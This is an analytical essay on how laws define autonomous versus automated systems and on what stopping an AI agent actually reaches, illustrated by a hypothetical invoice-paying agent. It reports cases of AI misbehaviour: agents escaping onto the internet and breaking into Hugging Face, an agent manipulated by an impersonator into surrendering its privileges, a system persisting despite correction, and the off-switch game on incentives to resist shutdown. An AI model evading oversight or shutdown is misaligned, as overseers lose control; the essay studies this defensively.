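The classification can also change with the staff rota. An employee watches the invoice agent from nine to five. If a test like the British one applied to office software, and if watching six agents at once counted as monitoring, the agent would be autonomous for the other four hours it runs each day, when it makes 160 payments worth a total of 320,000 euros.

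### Decisions about people

In data protection law, a "solely automated" decision is one in which no person really takes part. Many other rules would call such a decision autonomous.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

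Human intervention is therefore a remedy for people who have faced a solely automated decision. Their right to ask for it does not make the decision any less automated. If it did, they would lose that right as soon as an organisation offered intervention.

European data protection authorities addressed token oversight in guidelines finalised in 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely pass on the machine's results. The oversight must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. On this view, the person must be able to override the machine and must also consider the case.

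The EU's Court of Justice took this further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind their score. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied the score and that its customers made the decisions.

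The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was insufficient. The score fell under Article 22 even though bank staff could presumably have lent the money anyway.

The UK put a similar test in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also permits many more solely automated decisions than before, subject to safeguards, but keeps the tighter limits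 on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

The EU may also allow more solely automated decisions without changing the test for which decisions count as solely automated. The Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, which Nannini and colleagues include in their analysis, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which such decisions are lawful. A company could then rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The proposed text keeps the words "based solely on automated processing", so an unused power to intervene would still not count as human involvement.

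Article 22 could apply to the invoice agent if the agent refused to pay, say, a freelance translator who depended on the money. The article protects individuals, not companies, and the refusal would have to affect the translator significantly. If it did, the button on the employee's dashboard would not affect the classification, which would depend on whether the employee had looked at that invoice and made a decision about it.

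A test of involvement is harder to apply than a test of ability. An inspector can try a stop button before the system goes into service, but to establish involvement, someone has to reconstruct what people did for each decision from records and working habits. That effort is probably worthwhile for a loan or a job application, where a person is entitled to a real decision. A test of ability makes more sense for a drone in shared airspace, where a controller needs to know in advance whether anyone can respond.

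### AI law and the duty to provide a stop

The EU's AI Act defines AI systems broadly and has a separate requirement about stopping them. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which a recital explains as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude from this definition only systems designed to work solely with full manual human involvement.

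Nannini and colleagues apply the phrase to agents and find that it covers both those that need confirmation for every action and those that carry out many steps alone. For the most independent agents, they adopt the fifth level of automation in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms. They distinguish this level from a system that could change its own goals without outside intervention, control or oversight, which they consider science fiction. If autonomy required the absence of all outside control, hardly any system that the Act has to regulate would be autonomous.

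Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 14(4)(d), these people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Both requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. If Article 3(1) treated a system as autonomous only when people could not intervene in it, every high-risk system that complied with Article 14 would lose the autonomy that brought it under the Act.

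These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Even then, the Act will not require a stop for the invoice agent unless it takes on a high-risk task. The agent is an AI system with a good deal of autonomy, but paying suppliers is not a high-risk use. The company chose to have a stop button and could remove it without violating Article 14.

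Other countries have begun to legislate on stopping AI. Perez cites South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

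Perez objects to the term "kill switch" because it makes stopping an AI system look like an engineering problem. He thinks it is harder to settle who may order a stop, on what evidence, and who is responsible if the stop comes too late or is wrong. He finds that US law has settled none of this for AI. Congress has not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI systems, and state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a running system.

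He examined forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate an interruption, what they must preserve or when the system may run again. The count depends on which instruments he chose, so it does not measure AI law as a whole. But it suggests that companies cannot assume the law requires a stop for every system it treats as autonomous.

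Authorities can also stop AI without any such law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore full access until 1 July. An invoice agent built on one of these models would have lost it without anyone pressing the button on the dashboard, but that would not have made the agent any less autonomous the day before.

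### What each rule counts

The table compares these rules with the EU's drone rule. It lists a rule under involvement if the rule depends on whether a machine can operate without people.

| Rule | What it counts | What decides the matter | Role of a stop or override |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU drone rule, Article 2(17) | Ability to intervene | Whether the remote pilot can intervene | Takes the flight out of the autonomous class, if stopping counts as intervening |
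| US Directive 3000.09 | Involvement | Whether the weapon can select and attack targets without further operator input | Creates a supervised subclass and can spare the weapon a senior review |
| UN expert group's text, 2026 | Involvement | Whether the weapon is capable of acting without intervention in these tasks | Separate measure, not binding |
| Vienna Convention, Article 8(5bis) | Ability to intervene | Whether the driving system is lawful; the article sets no classes | One of two ways to comply |
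| Germany, 2017 | Ability to intervene | Whether a driver can take over from the automated function | Part of the definition of "automated" |
| Germany, 2021 | Involvement | Whether the car can drive in its approved area without a driver | Duty: a supervisor must be able to deactivate the car |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Monitoring | Whether someone is watching in order to intervene immediately | None by itself |
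| GDPR Article 22, with the SCHUFA judgment | Actual involvement | Whether a person really made the decision | An unused override does not count |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Actual involvement | Whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision | An unused override does not count |
| EU AI Act | Involvement, by degree | Whether the system has some independence from people | Duty for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |

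## Apply the ability-to-intervene test to an AI agent

Article 2(17) of the EU's drone regulation defines a term for rules about unmanned aircraft, so it does not govern AI agents. Someone could still use its criterion in a contract, an insurance policy or a company's internal rules. The closest equivalent would be that an AI agent is autonomous if its operator cannot intervene while it runs.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent adopts that sentence as its test and calls every other agent automated. Its employee has a stop button, but whether that makes the invoice agent automated depends on who the operator is, what "able" requires, whether pressing a stop button counts as intervening, and how much of the agent's work the test covers at once. Other rules help settle these points in aviation, but nobody has settled them for office software.

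### Who counts as the operator

Drone law distinguishes the operator from the remote pilot. The European Commission's regulation defines the "UAS operator", often a company, as any person or organisation that operates a drone. The definition of autonomous operation depends on the remote pilot, not the operator. C-UAS Hub's *Remote Pilot*, a glossary entry that refers to EASA, defines the pilot as the person responsible for safely conducting the flight. A manufacturer that can disable the drone from its headquarters is not the remote pilot, so its power to do so doesn't affect the classification.

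The invoice agent has no such division of roles. The employee, the company's IT staff and the model's supplier can each halt part of it. Perez lists six points where someone could halt a running agent, including the processors and the electricity supply, and those who typically control these points include chip makers and power companies. If all of them counted as operators, the test would class every agent that runs on mains power as automated.

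The company as a whole might be the operator. *AIA Task Force on Autonomy (TFA)*, a policy paper from the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, similarly recommends that "person", in the American definition of a pilot in command, be read to include the entire organisation responsible for the safety of the flight. On this reading, the invoice agent would be automated late in the evening as long as someone in IT was on call. The idea suits a team in which each member handles part of a flight, but it also lets an organisation claim an ability to intervene that no single person in it has.

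The EU's AI Act does not identify a single operator that the test could use either. Perez lists four actors with some power to halt a high-risk system: the human overseer, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), the provider (the one that puts it on the market) and the public authority that supervises the market. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties, while the developer may continue to run the model. Perez points out that the duty to act can then fall on the party less able to stop the system. Osmond and Jego argue that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down once a company builds someone else's model into its own program and connects it to a live database. The invoice company has done more or less that.

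Being able to stop an agent is not enough to make someone its operator. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because it was told to by a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. That stranger could intervene, but nobody would want the agent's classification to depend on that. The most sensible candidate for operator is the employee the company assigned to watch the agent, since that job is the closest to a remote pilot's.

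### What it takes to be able

"Able" could describe the equipment or the person. If it describes the equipment, the employee is able to intervene whenever a button is connected, even while asleep at home. If it describes the person, someone who knows what the button does must be within reach of it.

JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, once defined an autonomous operation in a way that partly supports both the equipment reading and the person reading. According to the text reprinted by the Aerospace Industries Association, it is a phase of flight without the possibility of "immediate pilot intervention", and this must be so "by design and under normal conditions". "By design" suggests that the test concerns the equipment, because a pilot who wanders off does not change how the drone was built. "Immediate" suggests that it concerns the person, because a pilot who has wandered off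 cannot intervene immediately. The EU definition has neither qualifier. Yet two definitions earlier, the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025) describes a warning function that lets pilots take "immediate and effective action". The drafters evidently knew how to specify immediate action, so its absence from the EU definition slightly favours the equipment reading.

The rest of drone law suggests that the test concerns the person's ability to intervene. EASA's *UAS.OPEN.010 General provisions*, which contains the open-category rules and the agency's guidance, requires pilots of class C1 drones, a fairly light class, to score at least 75 per cent on a 40-question online exam. The syllabus includes "automatic flight modes, override and manual intervention". Pilots who fly class C2 drones closer to people must answer another 30 questions and practise until they can control the drone well enough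 that the outcome of a manoeuvre is "never seriously in doubt". Pilots of the lightest drones need only be familiar with the manufacturer's instructions. An employee who monitors an AI agent from a dashboard doesn't have to pass any exam.

On the equipment reading, the invoice agent is automated for all twelve hours it runs. If the employee has to be present, it is automated from nine to five and autonomous for the other four hours. In those four hours it makes 160 payments, using the same model, program and bank key as when the employee is there. On a strict view, the employee's half-hour lunch break would add 20 autonomous payments unless a colleague took over the desk.

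This is less absurd than it sounds, because Article 2(17) classifies operations rather than machines. A single label for the agent in a register could therefore be wrong for part of the day. A more serious weakness is that presence is such a low requirement. An employee who sat at the dashboard reading a newspaper would satisfy this reading, though not the British rule for cars, which requires monitoring.

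Some American schemes classify the unattended hours differently, or not at all. An FAA advisory committee on drone flights beyond the pilot's sight proposed four levels, which the Aerospace Industries Association also reprints. At the top level, "autonomous", no human can engage during the flight. One level down, "fully/highly automated", a human supervises but no pilot intervenes tactically. The invoice agent fits neither level at six in the evening, because someone could engage with it but nobody is supervising it. A US Department of Defense roadmap in the same appendix calls a system fully autonomous if it turns human goals into tasks and performs them without human interaction, even if a person could still step in during an emergency. By that definition, the invoice agent is fully autonomous both at noon and at six in the evening.

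### Whether stopping is intervening

The employee's button can only end the agent's main process. If intervening means redirecting or overriding, the employee cannot intervene at any hour.

The official wording is compatible with both views. According to the C-UAS Hub glossary, a pilot who watches an automatic flight must remain "able to intervene and change the course at any time". "Change the course" may explain what "intervene" means, or it may add a further power, in which case there must be some way to intervene without changing the course. The UK CAA guidance refers to a pilot who can "intervene in the flight", which could include ending it.

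*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the system carries on as before. This definition would exclude the invoice button. Herrmann places intervention between shutting a system down completely and letting it run. In his simplest example, "stop and resume", a driver halts a self-parking car when a group of small children approaches, until they have passed.

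He explains the difference with the automatic brakes on lorries. These sometimes trigger when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch the system off at junctions and occasionally forget to switch it on again. A button that paused automatic braking for a set time would be a means of intervention in his sense, but the off switch is not.

The invoice button only turns the agent off, so it doesn't meet Herrmann's definition. A button that paused payments for ten minutes and then let the agent continue would meet it, as would a way to refuse or change a single payment. Herrmann gives a similar example of a warehouse where an AI component reorders goods, and a person must be able to review an order and adjust its timing or quantity before it goes ahead. A modest change to the dashboard could therefore move the invoice agent from one class to the other. But Herrmann was working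 out how to design useful controls, and his definition suits that purpose better than classification. It would be strange if a person who could shut a system down were less able to interfere with it than one who could only pause it.

Ordinary usage supports the wider reading, since someone who breaks up a fight has intervened. But that reading fits payments better than flying. A drone pilot who can only cut the motors can't follow an air traffic controller's instruction to turn left. An employee who shuts down the invoice agent prevents the next wrong payment, unless the transfer is already on its way, and the main drawback is that some suppliers are paid late. It seems reasonable to count stopping as intervening where it achieves most of what a correction would, but that has to be shown for each task, and the existence of a stop button isn't enough to show it.

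### One payment, one day or the whole agent

A drone operation usually has a take-off and a landing, but an AI agent has no obvious equivalent. The test could apply to a single payment, to the daily run from eight to eight, or to the agent as a product.

The agent as a product has a stop button, so it is automated under this test. The daily run is harder to classify if the employee must be present to count as able to intervene. The employee is present for eight of the run's twelve hours, so the run is automated if being able to intervene at some point is enough, and autonomous if someone must be able to intervene throughout.

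The agent is autonomous when judged on a single payment, even at noon, because the employee learns of the payment only after the money is gone for good. Stopping the agent then protects later payments but can't recover this one. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price also judge by the single decision. Perez reports that they consider a human to be in the loop if she can intervene "in an individual decision".

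Small units make sense when each action can do lasting harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, sets the permitted level of automation for each action based on five properties: how much harm a wrong action would do, whether and how fast someone can undo it, how the time available compares with the time a competent person needs to review it, whether there is an independent check, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs. Reversibility matters most, because it "converts an error into a cost".

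By those criteria, reading an invoice and paying it should be treated differently. The company can correct a misread amount before the payment goes out, but it cannot undo the transfer, and a fraudster may have written the invoice. The Aerospace Industries Association, like Shively, prefers to treat each function of an aircraft separately. The drawback is that the agent then has several classes instead of one. A company that needs a single class, perhaps for a tender document, could reasonably use that of the action that is hardest to undo.

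### The invoice agent under each reading

The first row of the table gives the reading that suits the company best. Each later row changes one element of it.

| Reading | Class of the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The employee is the operator, a button is enough, stopping counts, and the unit is the whole agent | Automated for 12 hours |
| Anyone who can cut the agent off is an operator | Automated for 12 hours, like nearly every other agent |
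| The employee must be present | Automated for 8 hours (320 payments), autonomous for 4 hours (160 payments) |
| The employee must be able to redirect, override or pause the agent | Autonomous for 12 hours |
| The employee must be able to intervene in each payment | Autonomous for all 480 payments |

The software is identical in every row. A contract that referred only to an operator "able to intervene" would let the company choose whichever row it preferred. A more precise contract might define an agent as autonomous whenever no trained person assigned to it is at a control that can halt it. Under that definition, the invoice agent would be autonomous for four hours a day, assuming the employee is trained.

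### Fixed steps and self-made plans

Whether people can stop a system and whether it makes its own plan are separate matters, and the two can combine in four ways.

| | The operator can stop it | The operator cannot stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **It follows fixed steps** | A monthly salary run that an employee can cancel: automated | Flight-envelope protection: autonomous by the test, though its rules are fixed |
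| **It makes its own plan** | The invoice agent while the employee is at the dashboard: not autonomous by the test, but not automated under the drone guidance either | The same agent without any stop: autonomous |

Envelope protection is software that limits commands that would take an aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. If a pilot tries to raise the nose so steeply that the wings would lose lift, the software holds it lower. The software doesn't plan towards a goal, and engineers can work out in advance what it will do. But it can override the pilots. Perez quotes the safety researchers Dekker and Woods, who write that such a subsystem "has the authority to take over control of the aircraft from the flight crew".

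The Aerospace Industries Association says the latest transport aircraft have automatic flight-control functions that the pilot on board cannot disable, and that this is "rightly called 'autonomy'". But its own appendix includes a definition from ASTM, a standards body, that supports the opposite conclusion. Under that definition, something is autonomous if it can, and has the authority to, determine a new course of action independently when there is no predefined plan. The invoice agent does this within its job, at any hour of the day, but envelope protection, one of those flight-control functions, does not.

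The ability-to-intervene test identifies who has final control. In envelope protection, the software has final control over that one function, while the crew still controls the rest of the aircraft. With the invoice agent, the employee has final control while at the dashboard, even though the software does all the planning. It is consistent to call envelope protection autonomous and the invoice agent automated, but those labels would give most people the wrong idea of both systems.

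Calling the invoice agent "automated" is also a problem because it meets only one of the drone guidance's two conditions for an automatic operation. A person can intervene, but the agent, like a drone that plans its own route, does not follow pre-programmed instructions.

The company's instruction to pay invoices that match the orders sets a goal and a condition but leaves the steps open. The agent is therefore not following pre-programmed instructions, though the company might argue that it is. If an invoice lacks an order number, the agent chooses whether to search old e-mails, pass the matter to a helper agent or set the invoice aside. A drone on a preset route makes no comparable choices. If the company had written every step into the program and used the model only to read amounts off scanned pages, the system would follow pre-programmed instructions, and with a stop button it would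 be automated in the full sense. Some systems will fall between these two cases.

The agent fits neither the automated nor the autonomous class. The company can say that its agent is not autonomous under the test it has adopted, but it cannot conclude from the drone rules that the agent is automated. The company would need a third term, like the US military's "operator-supervised autonomous".

Work on AI agents mostly avoids the gap by leaving the power to stop an agent out of the definition. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, calls an agent autonomous if it plans several steps, uses outside tools, keeps its state between interactions and can act without approval for each step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) follows the OECD, an intergovernmental body, in describing autonomy as the ability to operate "independent of human intervention or guidance". An agent that needs no help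 is autonomous in this sense even if ten people can stop it, so the OECD's description differs from the drone rule, although both mention intervention.

### The case for the test

Despite these difficulties, one advantage of the test is that an outsider can apply it by pressing the button, and two inspectors would probably agree about the result. To find out whether the invoice agent makes its own plans, they would have to study the program and the model, and they still might not be able to predict the agent's next step.

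Pressing the stop button shows that the equipment worked on the day of the inspection. If the operator must also be present and competent, the inspector needs the staff rota and some evidence of training, which makes the test less simple. Outsiders may be unable to test the button at all. Perez cites a 2025 review of thirty deployed agents that found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and almost nothing about oversight or stop features. The test's simplicity therefore helps an authority with a right to inspect, but a customer choosing between two agents would gain little from it.

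The test is also useful because, unlike a definition based on planning, it identifies a person who could have intervened. If the agent pays a fraudster, the company knows whom to ask why nobody stopped the payment.

A person can be able to stop a system without having a duty to do so. Every rider who passed the man at Davis station could have pressed the stop, but none had been given that job. The AI Act has a similar gap. It requires a built-in stop but, as Perez notes, does not specify who may order a halt. A person assigned to oversee a system may also be there mainly to take the blame. Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that designers have reasons to keep a human in the loop even if that human can do nothing effective. They adopt Elish and Hwang's term "liability sponge" for someone who bears responsibility without having control. An employee who watches six agents and learns of payments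 after they have been sent could easily become one. The test helps hold people accountable only if the company has also given someone the duty and the means to act.

The argument about incentives is probably the best of the three. If the law put heavier duties on autonomous systems, makers could reduce those duties by adding a way to stop the system, and more systems would have one. More systems need one. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm, and in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 he analysed, nobody stopped the system. When a stop was possible but absent, and the system was agentic or the harm was physical, the system mostly lacked the technical capacity to be stopped. He also finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not provide for halting a model already running.

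But makers would get the reward for any button that changed the label, so they would have no reason to build a better one. The invoice company could add its button in an afternoon, and the agent would choose whom to pay exactly as before. Osmond and Jego warn that definitions can create "safe harbours", designs that escape a rule because of its wording. In their example, regulators reserve the term "agentic AI" for the top two of five levels of autonomy, which leaves out Level 3 agents that already plan and act through tools. An exemption for anything with a stop button would be much easier to qualify for than that one.

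Lawmakers could reward operators for maintaining a working stop without relabelling their systems as automated. The US directive on weapons exempts some supervised weapons from a senior review but still calls them autonomous. Similarly, a rule for payment agents could require fewer audits when someone has tested an agent's stop and assigned a person to use it, while keeping the agent in the same class.

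The ability-to-intervene test also makes it harder to learn from experience. Perez found that stops became more likely as the system became more autonomous. He could hardly have looked for this pattern under this test, because any system its operator managed to stop would, by definition, not have been autonomous at the time.

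## Check what the stop reaches and whether the agent lets it work

After someone presses the invoice company's stop button, 12 queued transfers worth 24,000 euros still leave the company's account, and the two helper agents still hold the bank key. The company has so far argued as if the button stopped the agent.

Anyone who wants to rely on a stop, whether for classification or for safety, should therefore inspect it. They should first list every place where activity can continue, so that they don't forget to test a helper agent. Then they should find out who can halt activity in each place, test the halt, confirm that it leaves a safe state, and set the conditions for restarting.

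### List every place where activity can continue

According to Perez, someone could halt an agent at six points, but none of them stops everything. If the supplier stops the model from producing text, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the company cuts off one tool, the program may try again or find another route to the same result. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to other programs, and someone can start the same program on another machine. Shutting down the model's servers leaves the program running, with its latest orders already sent.

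Interventions further down are even less precise. Export controls on processors affect who can acquire them, but not what the owners run on them. Cutting the electricity stops only the local machines and may destroy the logs of what the agent did. A halt at any of the six points also cannot recall a message or payment already sent.

For the invoice agent, the list might look like this.

| Place | What continues after the employee presses the button | Who can halt it |
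|---|---|---|
| Main process | Nothing | The employee |
| Helper agents | Both keep running | IT staff |
| Payment queue | 12 transfers worth 24,000 euros go out | The bank, if it can hold submitted orders |
| Bank key | It stays valid for any program with a copy | The bank, at the company's request |
| Scheduled jobs | Any job that starts the agent each morning will start it again at 08:00 | IT staff |
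| Model | It keeps answering the helpers | The model's supplier |

The company wanted to call the agent automated because its employee could stop it. But the employee can stop only one of several programs, so the label doesn't hold even on the reading most favorable to the company. The label would be easier to defend if the button also ended the helpers, cancelled the key and held the queue.

### Find out who can halt each part, and who may

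Perez distinguishes being able to halt something from being allowed to. His framework has four questions: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. He applies them to four types of stop.

| Type of stop | What people can stop | Who may stop it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (escalator) | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard that anyone can see | Anyone's |
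| Sequenced (process plant) | The process, in stages, because an abrupt halt is itself dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds fixed in advance | That of certified experts and officials |
| Networked (railway) | One train, with effects on the trains around it | Passengers, drivers and controllers, each in their own way | Rules for each role, and a signal that reaches someone who can act | That of passengers and staff |
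| Distributed (AI agent) | Parts of the system, while other parts and past effects remain | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement, on records the system may be able to corrupt | That of developer, deployer and user, with no set way to combine it |

The order is only roughly one of difficulty. Perez does not think a railway stop is necessarily harder than a plant shutdown, since the two are hard in different ways. An AI agent can combine all their difficulties, and it may also act to get around the stop, which no escalator or train does.

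The invoice company has answered only part of the first question. Suppose the employee sees a suspicious payment and presses the button, but only the finance director, who is on a plane, may ask the bank to cancel the key. The helpers then keep their access until the plane lands. After a refinery fire in 2012, California addressed a similar problem, where people who saw a danger might not have the authority to act on it. Perez recounts that refinery employers must now let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The company could adopt a similar rule by naming someone on every shift who may have the key cancelled.

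People also need to recognise the evidence. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned the control room of high pressure. The staff put it down to a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes, but the cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. With AI agents, the evidence may be spread over many small steps that each look sensible. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95 per cent of such violations, on average three to four steps before they happened. Such a monitor might detect that an invoice agent had changed a supplier's bank details, raised its payment limit, and then moved its invoice to the front of the queue.

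Someone outside the company may be the first to notice a problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. This stop would not count under the ability-to-intervene test, because Hugging Face did not operate the agents, but it mattered a great deal for safety. The list of people who can halt an agent should therefore include those its actions reach, especially the bank in the case of the invoice agent.

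### Test the halt

A useful test has to resemble the situation in which someone would need the stop. The invoice company could queue 12 transfers of one euro each, set both helpers to work, press the button and wait. It should then check the bank's records, since the dashboard may show the agent as stopped as soon as the main process ends. If 12 euros have left the account, the company has found the gap and lost 12 euros instead of 24,000.

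The company should repeat the test whenever it adds a tool or a helper, and periodically even if nothing seems to have changed. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, the software was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

The test should also cover what the person who presses the button is told. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that it had reached anyone, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track. An employee who presses the button and sees no change might also do something rash, such as unplugging the server and losing the logs.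 A message like "main process ended, two helpers running, 12 transfers pending" would help much more than a red light.

### Confirm that the system is in a safe state

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on. If a robot arm is holding a heavy part, a category 0 stop might let the part fall, a category 1 stop could set it down before cutting the power, and a category 2 stop could hold it in place.

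The standard is about machines, but the distinction carries over fairly well to software. The invoice button resembles a category 0 stop because it ends the main process at whatever point it has reached. If that happens after the agent has sent a transfer but before it has marked the invoice as paid, the agent will find the invoice unpaid after a restart and pay it again, by a transfer that nobody can recall. A category 1 stop in software would block outgoing payments, deal with the queue, record the status of every invoice, and only then end the programs and cancel the key. A category 2 stop would pause the agent with its programs loaded and its key still valid, which makes resuming easy but leaves everything in place for another payment.

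A controlled stop is usually better for payments, as long as it blocks them first. An agent that makes 40 payments an hour would send another ten, worth 20,000 euros, if it spent fifteen minutes tidying up before it stopped paying.

Someone then has to confirm that the halted system does no further harm. For the invoice agent, this means checking that the bank rejects the old key, the queue is empty or on hold, the helpers have ended, no scheduled job will restart them, and every invoice has a known status. The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to halt in a safe state, but Perez notes that it does not define a safe state, so the company would need to write a list of checks like this even if the Act applied.

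A system's safe state may itself depend on something that has to keep running, so an assessment should also check what maintains it. In July 2013, the crew of a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil parked it for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

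Software can have the same weakness. If a filter program is holding back the 12 transfers and a technician switches off its server as a precaution, the transfers may go out.

### Set the conditions for restarting

The employee who stops the agent will soon hear from suppliers who want to be paid, and the easiest response is to restart it. So the company should decide beforehand who may restart the agent and what they must show first.

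Aviation has a well-developed procedure for grounding aircraft and returning them to service. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence and set no date for its return. Airlines could not fly it again until November 2020, when the agency specified the corrections each aircraft needed "before further flight". Perez describes a sequence of detection, halt, investigation, repair, validation and conditional return, and finds no equivalent in AI governance.

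For the invoice agent, the sequence would require someone to find out why it made the wrong payment, correct the fault and repeat the case that went wrong. The company would also check its records against the bank's, to avoid paying any invoice twice, and obtain a new key. It could then let the agent resume with a low payment limit. Anthropic likewise brought back its withdrawn models in stages, after training a classifier to block the known way around their safeguards.

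A company can also set up the agent to run only while someone keeps renewing its permission. Perez reports proposals to build this into the processors that AI models run on. A much simpler version would be a bank key that expired every hour unless the employee renewed it. If the employee went home and forgot about the agent, the payments would stop when the key expired.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

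Perez's study of AI incidents suggests that people generally don't manage to stop harmful AI systems without this preparation. He took his cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms maintained by a non-profit. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the cases without seeing each other's answers. Perez excluded 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was only incidental to the harm. About 80 per cent of the remaining 1,213 incidents (972) involved no stop.

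In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the study classes the case as one without a stop because it does not count a withdrawal made after the harm was complete.

When a harmful AI system is stopped, it is usually because an institution decided to stop it. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, agencies or governments ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34.

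In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, because legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. That ratio depends heavily on the study's rule that deepfakes and similar content count as a legal gap. But for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. The invoice agent's incomplete button would also be a technical gap.

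Stops were more common with more autonomous systems. They occurred in 18 per cent of incidents with non-agentic tools, 23 per cent with systems that assist a human decision and 32 per cent with agentic systems. The pattern remained when Perez controlled for the type of harm.

This doesn't show that autonomous systems are easier to stop. Institutions made most of the stops. California, for example, suspended the testing permit of the driverless-car company Pony.ai in 2021. An agency may act faster when a machine moves about by itself. Perez says his evidence can't show whether institutions are warier of such machines or the machines are more dangerous.

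The numbers are also small and uncertain. Only 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems, so the 32 per cent figure rests on 38 stops. The two models' labels for what had stopped the system matched in about 80 per cent of cases. Their labels for how autonomous it was matched less often, and Perez settled disputed cases himself. When he checked 24 mostly difficult cases where the labels matched, he changed five. The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so it probably misses cases where an employee quietly stops an agent before it does any damage. The true share of stops may therefore be higher.

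The study classifies only two of the 1,213 incidents as involving a system that resisted being stopped, and neither clearly shows a machine acting to avoid being shut down. In 2022, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### When an agent has reason to leave its off switch alone

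The theoretical worry is about systems that are better at pursuing their goals. A running system can usually do more for its goal than one that is off, so staying on is useful to it even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such a system would still let a person switch it off.

In their game, a robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human; announce the plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure how good or bad the plan is for her.

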